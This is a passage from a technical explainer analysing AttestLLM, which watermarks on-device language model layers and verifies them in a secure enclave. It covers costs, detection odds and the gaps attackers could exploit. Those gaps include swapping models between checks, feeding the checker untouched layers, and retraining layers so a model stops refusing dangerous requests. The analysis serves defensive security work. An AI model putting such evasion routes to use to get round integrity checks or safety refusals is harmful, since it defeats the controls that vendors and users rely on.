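Here, x is the layer's recorded input, T is the original layer, and T′ is the marked one. P is a secret projection matrix that reduces the layer's output to one number per signature bit, and s is the signature. The first term is small when the projected output matches the signature. The second adds up the squared changes to the weights, which penalises large departures from the original layer. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.001.

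This loss omits DeepAttest's L₀, so the vendor doesn't have to train the whole model on its original task and can work on one layer at a time with only 64 texts. But the loss doesn't directly measure whether the model still writes well. Keeping the weights close to their old values is a reasonable substitute, though small changes in dozens of layers could add up, so the vendor has to test the finished model.

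Another change is that training adjusts P along with the layer, whereas DeepAttest's X is random and fixed. This makes embedding easier because some of the fitting can happen in the matrix instead of the model. It probably also makes unmarked models look more like marked ones.

### Repairing the mark after quantisation

Zhang and colleagues embed the signature twice. They first use gradient descent on the full-precision model, which calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After 20 passes, they quantise the layer. The rounding slightly alters the layer's output and flips some of the signature bits.

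Gradient descent cannot repair these bits directly, because a quantised weight can no longer change slightly. Zhang and colleagues switch to zeroth-order optimisation, which replaces the calculation with trial and error:

1. Select a small subset of the layer's weights (the earlier version of the paper uses 100).
2. Generate a random change p for those weights.
3. Run the layer with p added and record the loss, L₊. Then run it with p subtracted and record L₋.
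4. Change the weights by −η × p × (L₊ − L₋)/2, where η is a step size.

The weights move in the direction of p if adding it gave the lower loss, making L₊ − L₋ negative, and in the opposite direction if subtracting it did. Zhang and colleagues repeat this 40 times. Each repetition needs only two runs of the layer and no derivatives, but a random direction is less reliable than a true gradient for reducing the loss, so they use this stage only for the repairs.

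AttestLLM calls the resulting signature "device-specific". *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that a single shared watermark identifies the vendor, while tracing a leak to one device requires a different fingerprint for each. To give each phone a unique signature, AttestLLM would have to repeat the optimisation on a server for every phone and ship each one its own model file. One signature for a whole product line would be enough against the reseller who installs an unapproved model, provided it stays secret, but extracting the keys from one phone would then compromise all of them.

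### Testing one layer without running the others

Normally a layer's input comes from the layer before it. To test layer 30 by feeding a trigger text into the model, the enclave would also have to copy in and run the 29 earlier layers, which would defeat the purpose of sampling.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by saving the input activations for every layer when they watermark the model. The phone stores them encrypted, along with the projection matrices and signatures. To test layer 30, the enclave decrypts the saved output of layer 29, copies in the weights of layer 30 from the REE, and runs only that layer. It then multiplies the output by the layer's projection matrix and converts each result to a 0 or 1. The share of these bits that match the signature is the watermark extraction rate (WER), and AttestLLM accepts only 100%.

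Dividing the 7.5 GB Llama model among its 32 layers gives at most 240 MB per layer, which fits in the 512 MB enclave. If the trigger texts average 20 tokens and each activation takes two bytes, the activations saved as input to each layer take up about another 10 MB, or more than 300 MB for all 32 layers. The enclave can leave most of these activations encrypted in ordinary storage and load only the parts it needs.

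Converting the results to bits also gives the check some tolerance. Two processors may round the same calculation differently in the last decimal place, but this rarely changes whether a number is closer to 0 or 1. For the same reason, a small change to the weights may leave every bit unchanged.

### What marking does to the model

Zhang and colleagues marked six models, each in 4-bit and 8-bit form, and recovered 100% of the signature in all 12 cases. For unmarked models, the extraction rate ranged from 55.5% to 81.3%, so the enclave would have blocked all of them.

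They measured text quality by perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better:

| Model | 4-bit, unmarked | 4-bit, marked | 8-bit, unmarked | 8-bit, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 10.84 | 10.92 | 9.88 | 9.92 |
| Llama 3 3B | 8.22 | 8.24 | 7.88 | 7.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.64 | 6.66 | 6.36 | 6.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.88 | 15.07 | 13.82 | 13.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.98 | 9.96 | 9.63 | 9.62 |
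| Phi-4 15B | 6.78 | 6.85 | 6.75 | 6.76 |

Zhang and colleagues report that marking raised perplexity by an average of 0.62% for the 4-bit models and 0.07% for the 8-bit ones. The 8-bit figure seems to have the wrong sign, since average perplexity is 0.07% lower for the marked models than for the unmarked ones. They also report that the 8-bit models lost 0.15% in accuracy on four multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks, but the individual results average out to a gain of that size. Either way, the differences are tiny. Quantisation does far more harm, as going from 8 to 4 bits raises the perplexity of the unmarked Llama 3 1B by almost 10%.

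Neither measure covers refusals or long conversations. A vendor that has tuned its model to decline dangerous requests would want to repeat its safety tests after marking the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether both embedding stages are necessary by trying each alone on Llama 3 1B. When they embedded only before quantisation, they recovered 97.19% of the bits, with a perplexity of 10.26. When they embedded only afterwards, they recovered all the bits, but perplexity was 10.84. With both stages, they recovered all the bits at a perplexity of 9.91.

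An extraction rate of 97.19% would make the system unusable. The model has 16 layers, which at 20 bits each would hold 320 bits, and 97.19% corresponds to 311 of them. If the nine wrong bits fell in nine different layers, more than half the layers of a legitimate model would fail the check. The stage after quantisation allows the vendor to require a perfect match without blocking its own customers.

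However, the perplexities in this experiment do not match the main results. Zhang and colleagues say they used the 4-bit model, which has a perplexity of 10.92 in the table above when marked with both stages. The 9.91 reported here is even lower than their 10.84 for the unmarked 4-bit model, and it is hard to see why a watermark would improve a model by almost 9%. Since the marked 8-bit model has a perplexity of 9.92, they may have mixed up the two models. The case for using both stages is plausible, but these numbers do not reliably measure how much quality that preserves.

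### Why every bit has to match

Each bit has only two possible values, so a model with no relation to the signature should get about half the bits right by chance. An unmarked model's score of 55.5% is close to that.

The 81.3% match rate for unmarked models is too high to be luck, and probably arises because training fits the projection matrix and the layer together. The penalty keeps the marked layer close to the original, so the two give similar outputs for the trigger texts. A matrix that turns the marked layer's output into the signature will then produce many of the same bits from the original layer. Part of the signature is effectively stored in the matrix, which the enclave supplies, and the model has to provide only the rest. Using a fixed random matrix, as DeepAttest does, should bring unmarked models closer to 50%, but the vendor would probably have to change the weights more to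 embed the same number of bits.

This matters for the chance that an unauthorised layer passes. Zhang and Koushanfar make the usual calculation for EmMark, treating each bit as a coin toss. On that assumption, the chance of matching a 40-bit signature is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and a 20-bit signature gives about one in a million. But if an unmarked layer matches each bit with a probability of 80%, and the bits are independent, the chance of matching all 20 is

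0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. That is some 12,000 times higher than for coin tosses.

Any looser rule would let unmarked layers pass much more often. If the enclave accepted 18 correct bits out of 20, the same unmarked layer would pass about 21% of the time. Shorter signatures also make false passes more likely. An unmarked layer with only 10 bits would pass about 11% of the time even under the strict rule.

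Checking several layers at once makes up for much of this. The chance that two independent 20-bit layers both pass is about one in 7,500. Testing the same layer again doesn't help, because the same weights and saved input will give the same result.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. An average of 80% could mean that every layer gets 16 of its 20 bits right, in which case none would pass, or that half the layers match perfectly and the other half match only 60% of their bits. In the second case, a random sample of two layers from a 16-layer model would pass 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues publish only an overall rate for each model, which cannot distinguish between these cases. A vendor could find out for its own product by running a range of unmarked models through the check and counting how many individual layers pass.

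It could also use longer signatures. With an 80% match per bit, a layer needs 62 bits to bring the chance of passing back down to one in a million. Later work suggests that activations have room for more. *SEAL* (Dai, Li et al., 2025) embeds signatures of up to 1,024 bits in language models. It takes facts that the model already gets right, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and edits the weights so that the internal activations for "Paris" line up with one of two secret directions, which stand for 0 and 1. After the edit, the model still answers "France".

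But Dai and colleagues want their mark to survive when a thief modifies the model. After fine-tuning, quantisation and other attempts to remove it, they still misread only 0.95% of the bits on average when they had access to the weights. In a 1,024-bit signature, that would be about ten errors, which is few enough to prove ownership but would fail a check that requires every bit to match. If a vendor allowed that many errors, its phones would also accept a model that a reseller had fine-tuned. For attestation, a signature should be long enough that other models fail the check, yet fragile enough that altering the authorised model breaks it.

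## How does the check run alongside inference, and what does it cost?

Every layer contains a signature, so the enclave can test any layer by itself, and it repeats these tests while the model is in use. The amount of work depends on the attestation interval f, which is the number of tokens generated between checks, and the sample size k, which is the number of layers tested in each check.

Zhang and colleagues use an interval of 100 tokens by default. They suggest about 50 where privacy is critical and 200 to 500 for ordinary conversation. In the first version of their paper, k is two for the 1B and 3B Llama models, four for the 8B Llama and both Qwen models, and six for Phi-4.

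### One round of AttestLLM

When the phone starts, secure boot verifies the hypervisor, which then creates the enclave. Each round after that follows the same steps:

1. A trusted timer starts the round. A token counter inside the inference program would follow f more exactly, but anyone who replaced that program could stop the counter.
2. The enclave picks k layers at random. Because the choice happens inside the TEE, software in the REE cannot know it in advance.
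3. The REE places those layers in a region of memory that the enclave can read but not write. The region uses virtio-pmem, a virtual device that presents part of the main system's memory to a virtual machine as if it were a memory chip.
4. The enclave copies the layers into its own private pages. Android can no longer reach these copies, so nobody can change a layer halfway through its test.
5. It decrypts the saved activations for those layers with AES, a standard cipher for which many Arm processors have special instructions.
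6. It runs each layer and decodes the signature bits.
7. If all the bits match the stored signature, inference continues. Otherwise the enclave raises an alert or resets the device.

### Where the design saves time

Testing only a sample of the layers saves the most work. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so testing four takes a ninth as much work as testing them all. Zhang and colleagues report a latency overhead of 6.9% for the 8-bit version of this model. If the overhead grows in proportion to the number of layers tested, testing every layer in every round would raise it to about 62%.

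The enclave also uses one thread to copy in the next layer while others test the layers already inside. If copying a layer takes one unit of time and testing it takes nine, four layers handled one at a time would take 40 units. With overlap they take 37, because only the first layer has to be copied before any testing can start.

Because each layer has its own saved input, several layers can run at once. The enclave limits the number of threads to what its memory and processor cores allow, and memory is the tighter limit for large models. At 8 bits, four layers of Qwen3-4B take up about 400 MB and fit together in the 512 MB enclave. A layer of the 8B Llama can be as large as 240 MB, so at most two fit. Phi-4's layers are up to 375 MB each, so an enclave holding one of that size has no room to copy in the next. It would have to split layers into smaller pieces or wait. The largest models therefore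 probably gain least from running layers in parallel.

Zhang and colleagues reserve the enclave's buffers in advance to avoid allocating memory in every round. The enclave also stops checking at the first layer that fails. This rejects a tampered model sooner but doesn't speed up the check on a legitimate phone, where every sampled layer has to pass.

Zhang and colleagues compared this pipeline with a version that copied and verified the layers in sequence. On the 8-bit Qwen3-4B, the pipeline cut the latency overhead from 8.9% to 6.9%, so each check added about 22% less latency. In the first version of the paper, copying and decryption together take about 10% of a check's time. Overlapping them with computation could have saved at most about 10%, so much of the gain probably came from testing layers in parallel.

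### DeepAttest stops the network during a check

DeepAttest, the 2019 system for image-recognition networks, starts a check at each request to run a network, which catches weights altered in storage. While the network is running, DeepAttest starts another check if the operating system reports a change to the memory holding the weights, or when a trusted timer goes off. Chen and colleagues included the timer in case an attacker has corrupted the operating system and its reports can't be trusted.

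DeepAttest suspends the network until the check finishes, so the model can't output an answer before then. The operating system also locks the relevant memory pages if it can. AttestLLM is designed to run alongside inference, so the model can keep generating during a check, and the user may read some of that text before the enclave finds a mismatch.

Chen and colleagues measured DeepAttest on a desktop computer with an Intel processor, assuming one check for every 100 images. Latency rose by 7.2% on average and energy use by 4.1%. No GPU with its own TEE was available, so they simulated one based on an Nvidia RTX 2080. In the simulation, latency rose by 4.4% on average and energy use by 1.2%.

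The overhead varied widely by network. On the CPU it was 0.7% for VGG16 and 1.9% for MobileNet. The average was 7.2%, so the two smallest networks, both under 3 MB, must have averaged about 13%. Entering and leaving an enclave takes at least some time however small the network is, and that time is a larger share of a small network's short run. Copying took up most of the check's time in these small networks. Overlapping the copying with computation made DeepAttest's checks 1.42 times as fast, a larger gain than AttestLLM gets from its pipeline.

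VGG16's 0.7% isn't directly comparable with AttestLLM's much higher percentages, because DeepAttest counts work in images and AttestLLM counts it in tokens. VGG16 needs about 25 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, while a four-billion-parameter language model needs about four billion per token. A check every 100 images is therefore spread over much more computation than a check every 100 tokens. DeepAttest also does less in each check, because it only averages and projects weights, while AttestLLM runs whole layers.

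### What Zhang and colleagues measured

Zhang and colleagues tested AttestLLM on a device with four fast Arm cores and four slower ones, and gave the checker four threads in its enclave. They published two versions of the results, both with a default interval of 100 tokens:

| Overhead compared with unchecked inference | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM latency, 4-bit average | 19.6% | 9.3% |
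| AttestLLM latency, 8-bit average | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| AttestLLM energy, 4-bit average | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| AttestLLM energy, 8-bit average | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-4B latency, 8-bit, without the pipeline | 17.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B latency, 8-bit, with the pipeline | 13.9% | 6.9% |
| Whole model in the TEE, latency, 4-bit average | 484.3% | 472.8% |
| Whole model in the TEE, latency, 8-bit average | 632.7% | 626.3% |
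| Whole model in the TEE, energy, 4-bit average | 192.5% | 87.8% |
| Whole model in the TEE, energy, 8-bit average | 248.9% | 247.2% |

All of AttestLLM's own overheads fell by about half between the first and revised versions, while the latency of running the whole model in the TEE barely changed and the pipeline's relative benefit stayed at about 22%. Such an even drop is more likely to have come from one change that shortened every round, such as faster code for running a layer or fewer trigger texts per test, than from several separate improvements. A vendor planning from the first version would expect to lose about a sixth of its 4-bit throughput, compared with about a twelfth in the revised version.

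Zhang and colleagues also report a roughly 30-fold energy advantage for AttestLLM over running the model in the TEE. The revised averages do not quite support this, since the ratio of the two overheads is 35 for the 8-bit models but only 12 for the 4-bit ones.

The most likely explanation is that the revised 4-bit energy overhead of the TEE baseline is missing a digit. It dropped from 192.5% to 87.8% between versions, while the other three baseline figures fell by less than 3%. If it should be 187.8%, the two factors become 26 and 35, which average about 30.

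Even then, the factor compares only the extra energy. In the 8-bit case, total energy per token is 3.47 times normal for the model in the TEE and 1.07 times normal for AttestLLM, so running the model in the TEE would use a little over three times as much battery per token.

The energy results also suggest that AttestLLM's checker and model may spend much of a round taking turns, or slowing each other down, even though the design lets them run side by side. If the model kept running at full power while the checker used additional cores, energy per token should rise by a larger percentage than latency. In the revised results, energy rises by less than latency, 7.3% compared with 9.3% for the 4-bit models and 7.0% compared with 8.3% for the 8-bit ones. This means the device used only about 80% of its normal power during the extra time. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepAttest,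 which suspends the neural network during the check.

### The cost of a round, counted in tokens

A simple model, which is not from the AttestLLM paper, helps to predict the overhead at other settings. If each round adds a fixed time C and generating a token normally takes time t, then

latency overhead ≈ C ÷ (f × t)

For the 8-bit Qwen3-4B, with k = 4 and f = 100, the overhead is 6.9%. That makes C equal to 6.9t, so every round costs about as much time as generating seven tokens. With C fixed at that value, changing the interval would have these effects:

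| Tokens between checks | Predicted latency overhead | Predicted loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| 200 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the same model with intervals of 50 to 300 tokens and samples of one to eight layers. The overhead fell as the interval grew and rose with the number of layers, which matches the formula. Going from 50 tokens to 100 saves almost seven percentage points, while going from 250 to 300 saves only about half a point. This fits the curve that a fixed time per round would produce, although in the first version of the paper they call the fall linear, and Chen and colleagues use the same word for DeepAttest. Beyond a few hundred tokens, a vendor gains little speed by checking less often, and a tampered model can run longer undetected.

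If every layer adds the same overhead, testing one layer per round would reduce the total to 1.7% and testing eight would raise it to 13.8%. A one-layer round would probably add somewhat more than 1.7%, since it still has to start the threads and has no second layer to overlap with.

The claim of uncompromised throughput is reasonable for long intervals between checks, but not for the settings that Zhang and colleagues use in their main results. Checking every 50 tokens reduces throughput by about one token in eight. To keep the overhead below 1% on this model, the phone would have to generate at least 690 tokens between checks. *MNN-AECS*, a study of energy use on phones, reports that answers are usually hundreds of tokens long, so many would finish before the first check.

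### Why computation costs more than copying

Memory traffic limits decoding speed, but by a rough estimate, copying layers into the enclave is not the check's main overhead. According to Qwen, Qwen3-4B has 3.6 billion parameters outside its embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. Divided among 36 layers, that is 100 million parameters per layer, or 0.1 GB at 8 bits each.

A round with k = 4 therefore copies about 0.4 GB. Over 100 tokens, that averages 4 MB per token, or about 0.1% of the roughly 4 GB of weights read to generate each token. The data may cross the memory bus five times, because the REE reads and writes it to prepare the shared region, the enclave reads and writes it to make a private copy, and the test reads it once more. That would still add only 0.5% to the traffic, far less than the measured overhead of 6.9%.

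Unless copying into an enclave is much slower than ordinary memory access, most of the checking time must go to computation. The timing breakdown in the paper's first version is consistent with this: running the layers and decoding their signatures takes about 90% of each check.

The check resembles prefill more than decoding because the enclave loads a layer once and then runs many trigger tokens through it. The amount of work in a round therefore depends on how many trigger tokens it uses.

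If the 64 trigger texts average 20 tokens and each round uses all of them, the enclave must process 1,280 tokens through four layers. That takes as much arithmetic as processing a prompt of about 142 tokens through all 36 layers. On Wang and colleagues' TZ-LLM board, which has the same mix of cores and the same amount of memory as Zhang and colleagues' device, an eight-billion-parameter model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the CPU. At that rate, a round with a model half the size would keep the four fast cores busy for more than 20 seconds.

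If such a board generates three or four tokens per second, decoding seven tokens would take about two seconds. So a round probably uses only a few of the trigger texts, or the enclave's code is much faster than Wang and colleagues' baseline. Some of the work may also run on cores that the model leaves idle, but the energy results make it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. A vendor with longer trigger texts, or more of them, can't count on the same 6.9%.

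### Costs that the averages leave out

Average latency overhead per token doesn't show whether users will notice a pause. On a phone that generates 13.2 tokens per second, a check that delays each token by about five milliseconds has the same average overhead as one that stops the text for half a second after every hundred tokens. Nobody will notice the even delay, but people may well see the text stutter if the check stops it for half a second. Zhang and colleagues did not measure pauses. The check at startup could also lengthen the wait for the first word, which an average over generated tokens does not include.

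They also did not measure a model running on an accelerator. When inference is faster, the same check adds a larger percentage to its running time. Chen and colleagues found this when they moved inference to a GPU but left DeepAttest's checker in the CPU's enclave. The overhead for VGG16 was 19.1%, compared with 0.7% when both ran on the CPU. Moving the checker to the simulated GPU as well reduced the overhead to 1.3%.

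The effect on a language model should be smaller, because accelerators speed up decoding much less than image recognition. If decoding ran 1.3 times as fast, as it did on Wang and colleagues' board, and each round still took the same time, the overhead on Qwen3-4B would rise from 6.9% to about 9%. The overhead could instead fall, because moving the model to the NPU would free CPU cores for the checker, and the two would then compete mainly for memory.

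Running the checker on the NPU might help more, because the check resembles prefill, which gains far more from an NPU than decoding does. The NPU would have to alternate between the model and the enclave. Wang and colleagues tested a comparable arrangement in TrustZone, where a protected language model shared the NPU with image-recognition apps in the normal world. The language model slowed by at most 3.0% more than when both ran in the normal world. Zhang and colleagues say a pKVM enclave can use an NPU, but they give no measurements of AttestLLM doing so.

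Heat can slow a phone more than the check does. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) reports that sustained use cut throughput by 15% on a Galaxy S24 Ultra and by 41.5% on an iPhone. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone already at 37 °C reached its temperature limit after running a small Qwen model at default settings for 40 seconds and 690 tokens. AttestLLM would have completed only six rounds of checks in that time at its default interval.

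The check might not heat the phone any faster. It raises energy per token by less than time per token, so the reported averages imply that power is 1–2% lower. But the phone would work for longer on each answer, and short tests on a cool device cannot show whether it would end up hotter.

A fixed timer could slow a hot phone further. Suppose the vendor sets the timer to the time a cool phone takes to generate 100 tokens. If heat then cuts the processor's speed by 41.5%, the phone generates only about 58 tokens between checks, and each check takes longer. The overhead on Qwen3-4B would rise from 6.9% to nearly 12%. To avoid this, the timer would have to adapt to the phone's actual speed, using a measurement that the REE cannot falsify.

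If Zhang and colleagues ran their unchecked model with pKVM already active, their overhead excludes the slowdown from pKVM's second translation table, which stays in use whether or not a check is running. Wang and colleagues found that such a table, when it used small memory pages, slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and by 9.8% at most.

The first version of their paper also calls for two defences in the REE: periodically moving the model's code and data in memory, and checking the inference program's path through its code. Its breakdown of the overhead covers only copying, decryption and verification. Moving 4 GB of weights once means reading and writing all of them, which takes about as much memory traffic as generating two tokens. Doing this once per conversation adds little traffic, but doing it in every round would add about 2% at the default interval.

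## What tampering does periodic sampling catch, and what can it miss?

Each round tests only a few layers, so the chance of catching tampering depends on how many layers someone has altered. A reseller who installs a different model changes every layer, so any sample will include altered ones. Someone who retrains four layers of the authorised model will probably pass one round, but will rarely pass ten in a row.

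### The chance of passing every check

Suppose a model has M layers, of which t are altered, and the enclave tests k in each round. The tampering escapes a round only if all k sampled layers come from the M − t unaltered ones. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and AttestLLM tests four of them at a time. If four layers are altered, the first pick misses them with a probability of 32/36. The second pick then misses them with a probability of 31/35, and so on:

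(32/36) × (31/35) × (30/34) × (29/33) ≈ 0.61

The general formula, which Zhang and colleagues give for AttestLLM, uses C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k items from n. Because every round draws a new sample, the chance of escaping r rounds is the chance of escaping one, multiplied by itself r times:

evasion probability = [C(M − t, k) ÷ C(M, k)]ʳ

At the default interval of 100 tokens, a conversation of 1,000 tokens has ten rounds. The probability that all ten miss the four altered layers is about 0.007. A single altered layer is much harder to find, because one round misses it with a probability of 32/36, or 0.89, and all ten miss it with a probability of 0.31.

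The chance of detection also varies between models, because the default sample sizes are not proportional to the number of layers. A single altered layer goes undetected through ten rounds 20% of the time in Phi-4, where the enclave tests six of 40 layers per round, and 48% of the time in the 3B Llama, where it tests two of 28.

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues calculate that two altered layers in the 3B Llama would have a 22% chance of escaping detection in one 1,000-token conversation, but less than a one in three million chance over ten such conversations. The phone will therefore almost certainly detect lasting tampering eventually, but not necessarily before it does harm in the first conversation.

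### How long tampering lasts

Let p be the chance of escaping one round, and E the average number of rounds up to and including the one that catches the tampering. There is always at least one round, and with probability p the wait starts again, so E = 1 + pE. Solving for E gives 1/(1 − p), and each round comes f tokens after the last:

expected tokens before detection = f ÷ (1 − p)

For Qwen3-8B at the default settings, the average wait before detection is about 257 tokens with four altered layers and 900 with one, or about 19 and 68 seconds at 13.2 tokens per second. These figures are for tampering that happens just after a check. If it happens at a random moment, the average wait is half an interval shorter.

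Some tampering goes undetected for much longer than the average. Reaching a 95% chance of detection takes seven rounds if four layers are altered and 26 rounds, or 2,600 tokens, if only one is.

The next table shows what other settings would do for a 36-layer model. Its overheads are estimates, scaled from the 6.9% measured for the 8-bit Qwen3-4B, assuming that every tested layer adds the same overhead.

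| Tokens between checks (f) | Layers per check (k) | Predicted latency overhead | Average tokens to detection, one altered layer | Average tokens to detection, four altered layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 6.9% | 900 | 235 |
| 50 | 4 | 13.8% | 450 | 128 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.5% | 1,800 | 470 |
| 100 | 4 | 6.9% | 900 | 257 |
| 100 | 8 | 13.8% | 450 | 153 |
| 200 | 4 | 3.5% | 1,800 | 513 |
| 200 | 8 | 6.9% | 900 | 307 |
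| 500 | 4 | 1.4% | 4,500 | 1,284 |

For one altered layer, the average wait is f × M ÷ k. The overhead is proportional to k ÷ f, so halving the wait doubles the overhead, whether the vendor changes k or f. With four altered layers, small, frequent samples catch the tampering slightly sooner than large, rare ones at the same overhead, though the fixed work of starting each round would offset some of that gain.

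A vendor could detect tampering sooner, without adding overhead, by testing the layers in a random order without repeats. Nine rounds of four would then cover all 36 layers, and the enclave would find a lasting change to one layer after 500 tokens on average and 900 at most. However, the REE hands over the layers, so it has a record of which ones the enclave has already tested. An attacker could alter those layers and be certain that the enclave wouldn't test them again until the next cycle. Mixing a few repeats into each round would remove that certainty.

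The formula counts rounds as the number of generated tokens divided by f, rounded down. An 80-token reply is shorter than f tokens, so it has no rounds and any tampering goes undetected. Five such replies get four checks in total if the token count carries over from one reply to the next, but none if it restarts with each reply.

AttestLLM also runs a check before inference begins, but a sample of four layers misses a single altered layer 89% of the time. Testing all 36 layers when the model loads would take about as long as generating 62 tokens. It would catch every detectable change made before loading, so periodic sampling would only be needed for later changes. If users mostly ask short questions, this full test would probably help more than sampling more often.

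### What the replacement tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of replacement on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. When they fine-tuned four layers, only those four failed the check. When they altered the whole model, every layer failed. They estimated that the partly altered model had a 0.35% chance of escaping detection for ten rounds, in line with the formula.

The partly altered model still had an overall extraction rate of 94.06%, the share of its signature bits that matched. If the bits are spread evenly across layers, the four fine-tuned layers must have matched only about 52% of theirs, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the fine-tuning evidently changed their outputs a great deal.

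The fully altered model matched 84.84% of bits, so its layers came much closer to passing. None of the 32 layers tested passed, but with so few layers, the true pass rate could be as high as 9%. At that rate, about three of the model's layers would pass, so any sample of four would still include at least one that fails. Sampling therefore handles the reseller's swap best. In the first version of the paper, a Llama 3 8B model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 matched 78.47% and also failed.

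### Changes that leave the signature intact

The formula assumes that any altered layer fails its test. Strictly, t should count only the altered layers with at least one wrong signature bit. If someone alters eight layers and only one has a wrong bit, the odds of detection are the same as for one altered layer. If none has a wrong bit, the model passes every round, however often the enclave checks.

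AttestLLM misses some small changes because it converts the results to bits. To reduce computation, its projection also uses only 40% of each layer's output channels, chosen in secret, so it would not detect a change confined to the other channels. An attacker without the keys could not deliberately target the unchecked channels, but a small change might fall entirely within them by luck.

Whether sampling catches tampering also depends on the trigger texts. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the dataset of SimCSE, a method for comparing the meaning of sentences. Someone might retrain a layer so that its output changes mainly for dangerous requests the model used to refuse. Ordinary sentences would then produce nearly the same activations as before, and the bits might all survive. A vendor could try to catch this by including such requests among its trigger texts.

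Watermarking research has mostly aimed for marks that survive changes to the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes weight watermarks designed to survive quantisation, pruning, fine-tuning and tampering. AttestLLM requires a perfect match, which makes its mark more sensitive to changes, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the smallest change that breaks a bit of the mark.

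Chen and colleagues tested DeepAttest by adding random noise to the marked layers, varying both the size of the noise and the share of weights it affected. They found wrong bits even at low levels of noise, which is good evidence that DeepAttest catches accidental corruption and crude edits. A deliberate change differs from random noise because an attacker can try to keep most of the layer's behaviour the same. Catching every such change requires an exact comparison with the golden model.

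AttestLLM puts signatures only in the transformer layers, not in the embeddings. In Llama 3 8B, the embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors, holds 525 million weights. No test uses this table, because the enclave starts each layer's test from saved activations. The check also doesn't cover the software that turns the model's final scores into text.

### The gap between check and use

A passing check applies only to the layers the enclave copied, at the moment it copied them. An attacker can still alter or swap the model after it passes a check and before it runs. The evasion formula assumes that altered layers stay altered, so it doesn't cover an attacker who restores the original weights before each round.

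De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, studied the gap between measurements in small embedded devices such as energy meters. Malware can change a device's program, falsify its readings, and restore the original program before the next measurement. The researchers point out that periodic measurements, even at random intervals, leave this gap open unless the time between them is shorter than the fastest malware needs to come and go.

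In one worked example, a simple controller running at 8 MHz takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second, to measure 4 KB of memory. To catch malware that needs a million cycles to do its work, the device could spend at most a million cycles on its own tasks between measurements. That would leave less than 22% of the processor's time for useful work.

For the 8-bit Qwen3-4B language model, a verification round takes about as long as generating seven tokens. Running a round after every token would make inference nearly eight times slower, and an attacker could still tamper with the model between rounds.

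De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues instead add a small hardware unit that records when anything last wrote to the program memory. The device includes this record in its signed measurement, and the verifier compares it with the time of the last authorised update. Restoring the original program is also a write, so the unit records that too. A variant for devices without a reliable clock records the verifier's most recent challenge instead of the time. Neither version slows the device's own program.

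AttestLLM can also miss a substituted model, and faster checks would not fix this. The REE both runs the model and supplies the layers for testing, so an attacker could run a different model while supplying layers from an untouched copy of the authorised one. Every signature would match, and the evasion probability would be 1 for any f and k. The watermark identifies only the weights that reach the enclave. Showing that the same weights produce the user's answers would require a further link between the tested memory and the running program.

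Random sampling prevents an easier deception, in which the attacker keeps only a few genuine layers and offers those, but only if the TEE chooses which layers to check. The revised AttestLLM paper is inconsistent about this. In one passage the TEE chooses them, and in another the REE does. If the REE chose, an attacker could avoid the altered layers.

### What the added defences contribute

Secure boot makes it harder to gain that much control. A locked phone starts only a hypervisor and kernel that pass verification, so the reseller cannot install a modified kernel that supplies false layers. But some phones let their owner unlock them. According to Android's *Security*, the owner of an unlocked phone can overwrite the partitions that contain pKVM, and nobody should then trust pKVM to isolate anything.

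Unlocking also invalidates the private data of protected virtual machines, which should keep the stored signatures from the reseller, but the reseller doesn't need them if the phone will now run without the checker. A remote party can see from the phone's key attestation certificate that it is unlocked, but a buyer is unlikely to look. If the check is purely local, the maker would have to prevent unlocking or make the assistant unusable afterwards.

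A response deadline guards against a kernel that denies the checker processor time. The virtual machine's own timer cannot enforce the deadline, because on Android, code in the untrusted host emulates that timer. The "trusted timer" in AttestLLM therefore has to run elsewhere, such as in the secure world, and reset the phone if no passing result arrives in time.

A tight deadline might also expose layers fetched from storage. By a rough estimate from speeds measured on other devices, reading four layers of the 8-bit Qwen3-4B from flash takes about 0.16 seconds, while copying them within memory takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. A busy phone can easily be late by more than the difference, so a vendor would risk resetting devices that nobody has tampered with. The deadline would not help if the phone had enough memory for two models.

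Shuffled storage makes it harder to change weights without hitting the signature. DeepAttest marks only about a tenth of the weights, so Chen and colleagues scatter the marked blocks at random among the others. If a share λ of all blocks is marked, the chance that the gap between two neighbouring marked blocks is at least s blocks long is

P(gap ≥ s) = e^(−λs)

With λ = 0.1, a gap can hold ten foreign blocks 37% of the time but 50 blocks only 0.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who blindly overwrites more than 4% of the memory has at most a 10% chance of missing every marked block.

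Shuffling the weights helps only if the attacker doesn't know their layout. The inference program has to find the weights to use them, so anyone who controls that program or the kernel can learn the layout too. Shuffling also doesn't stop a reseller from leaving the old model unchanged and loading another.

### Can the operating system report on itself?

Page monitoring comes closest to the record of writes that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues use. The operating system watches the memory pages that hold the model and triggers a check when one changes. If it reports changes accurately, the enclave can test the changed layer immediately, and detection takes far less time than the table above shows. If the operating system hides or misreports changes, detection may take far longer.

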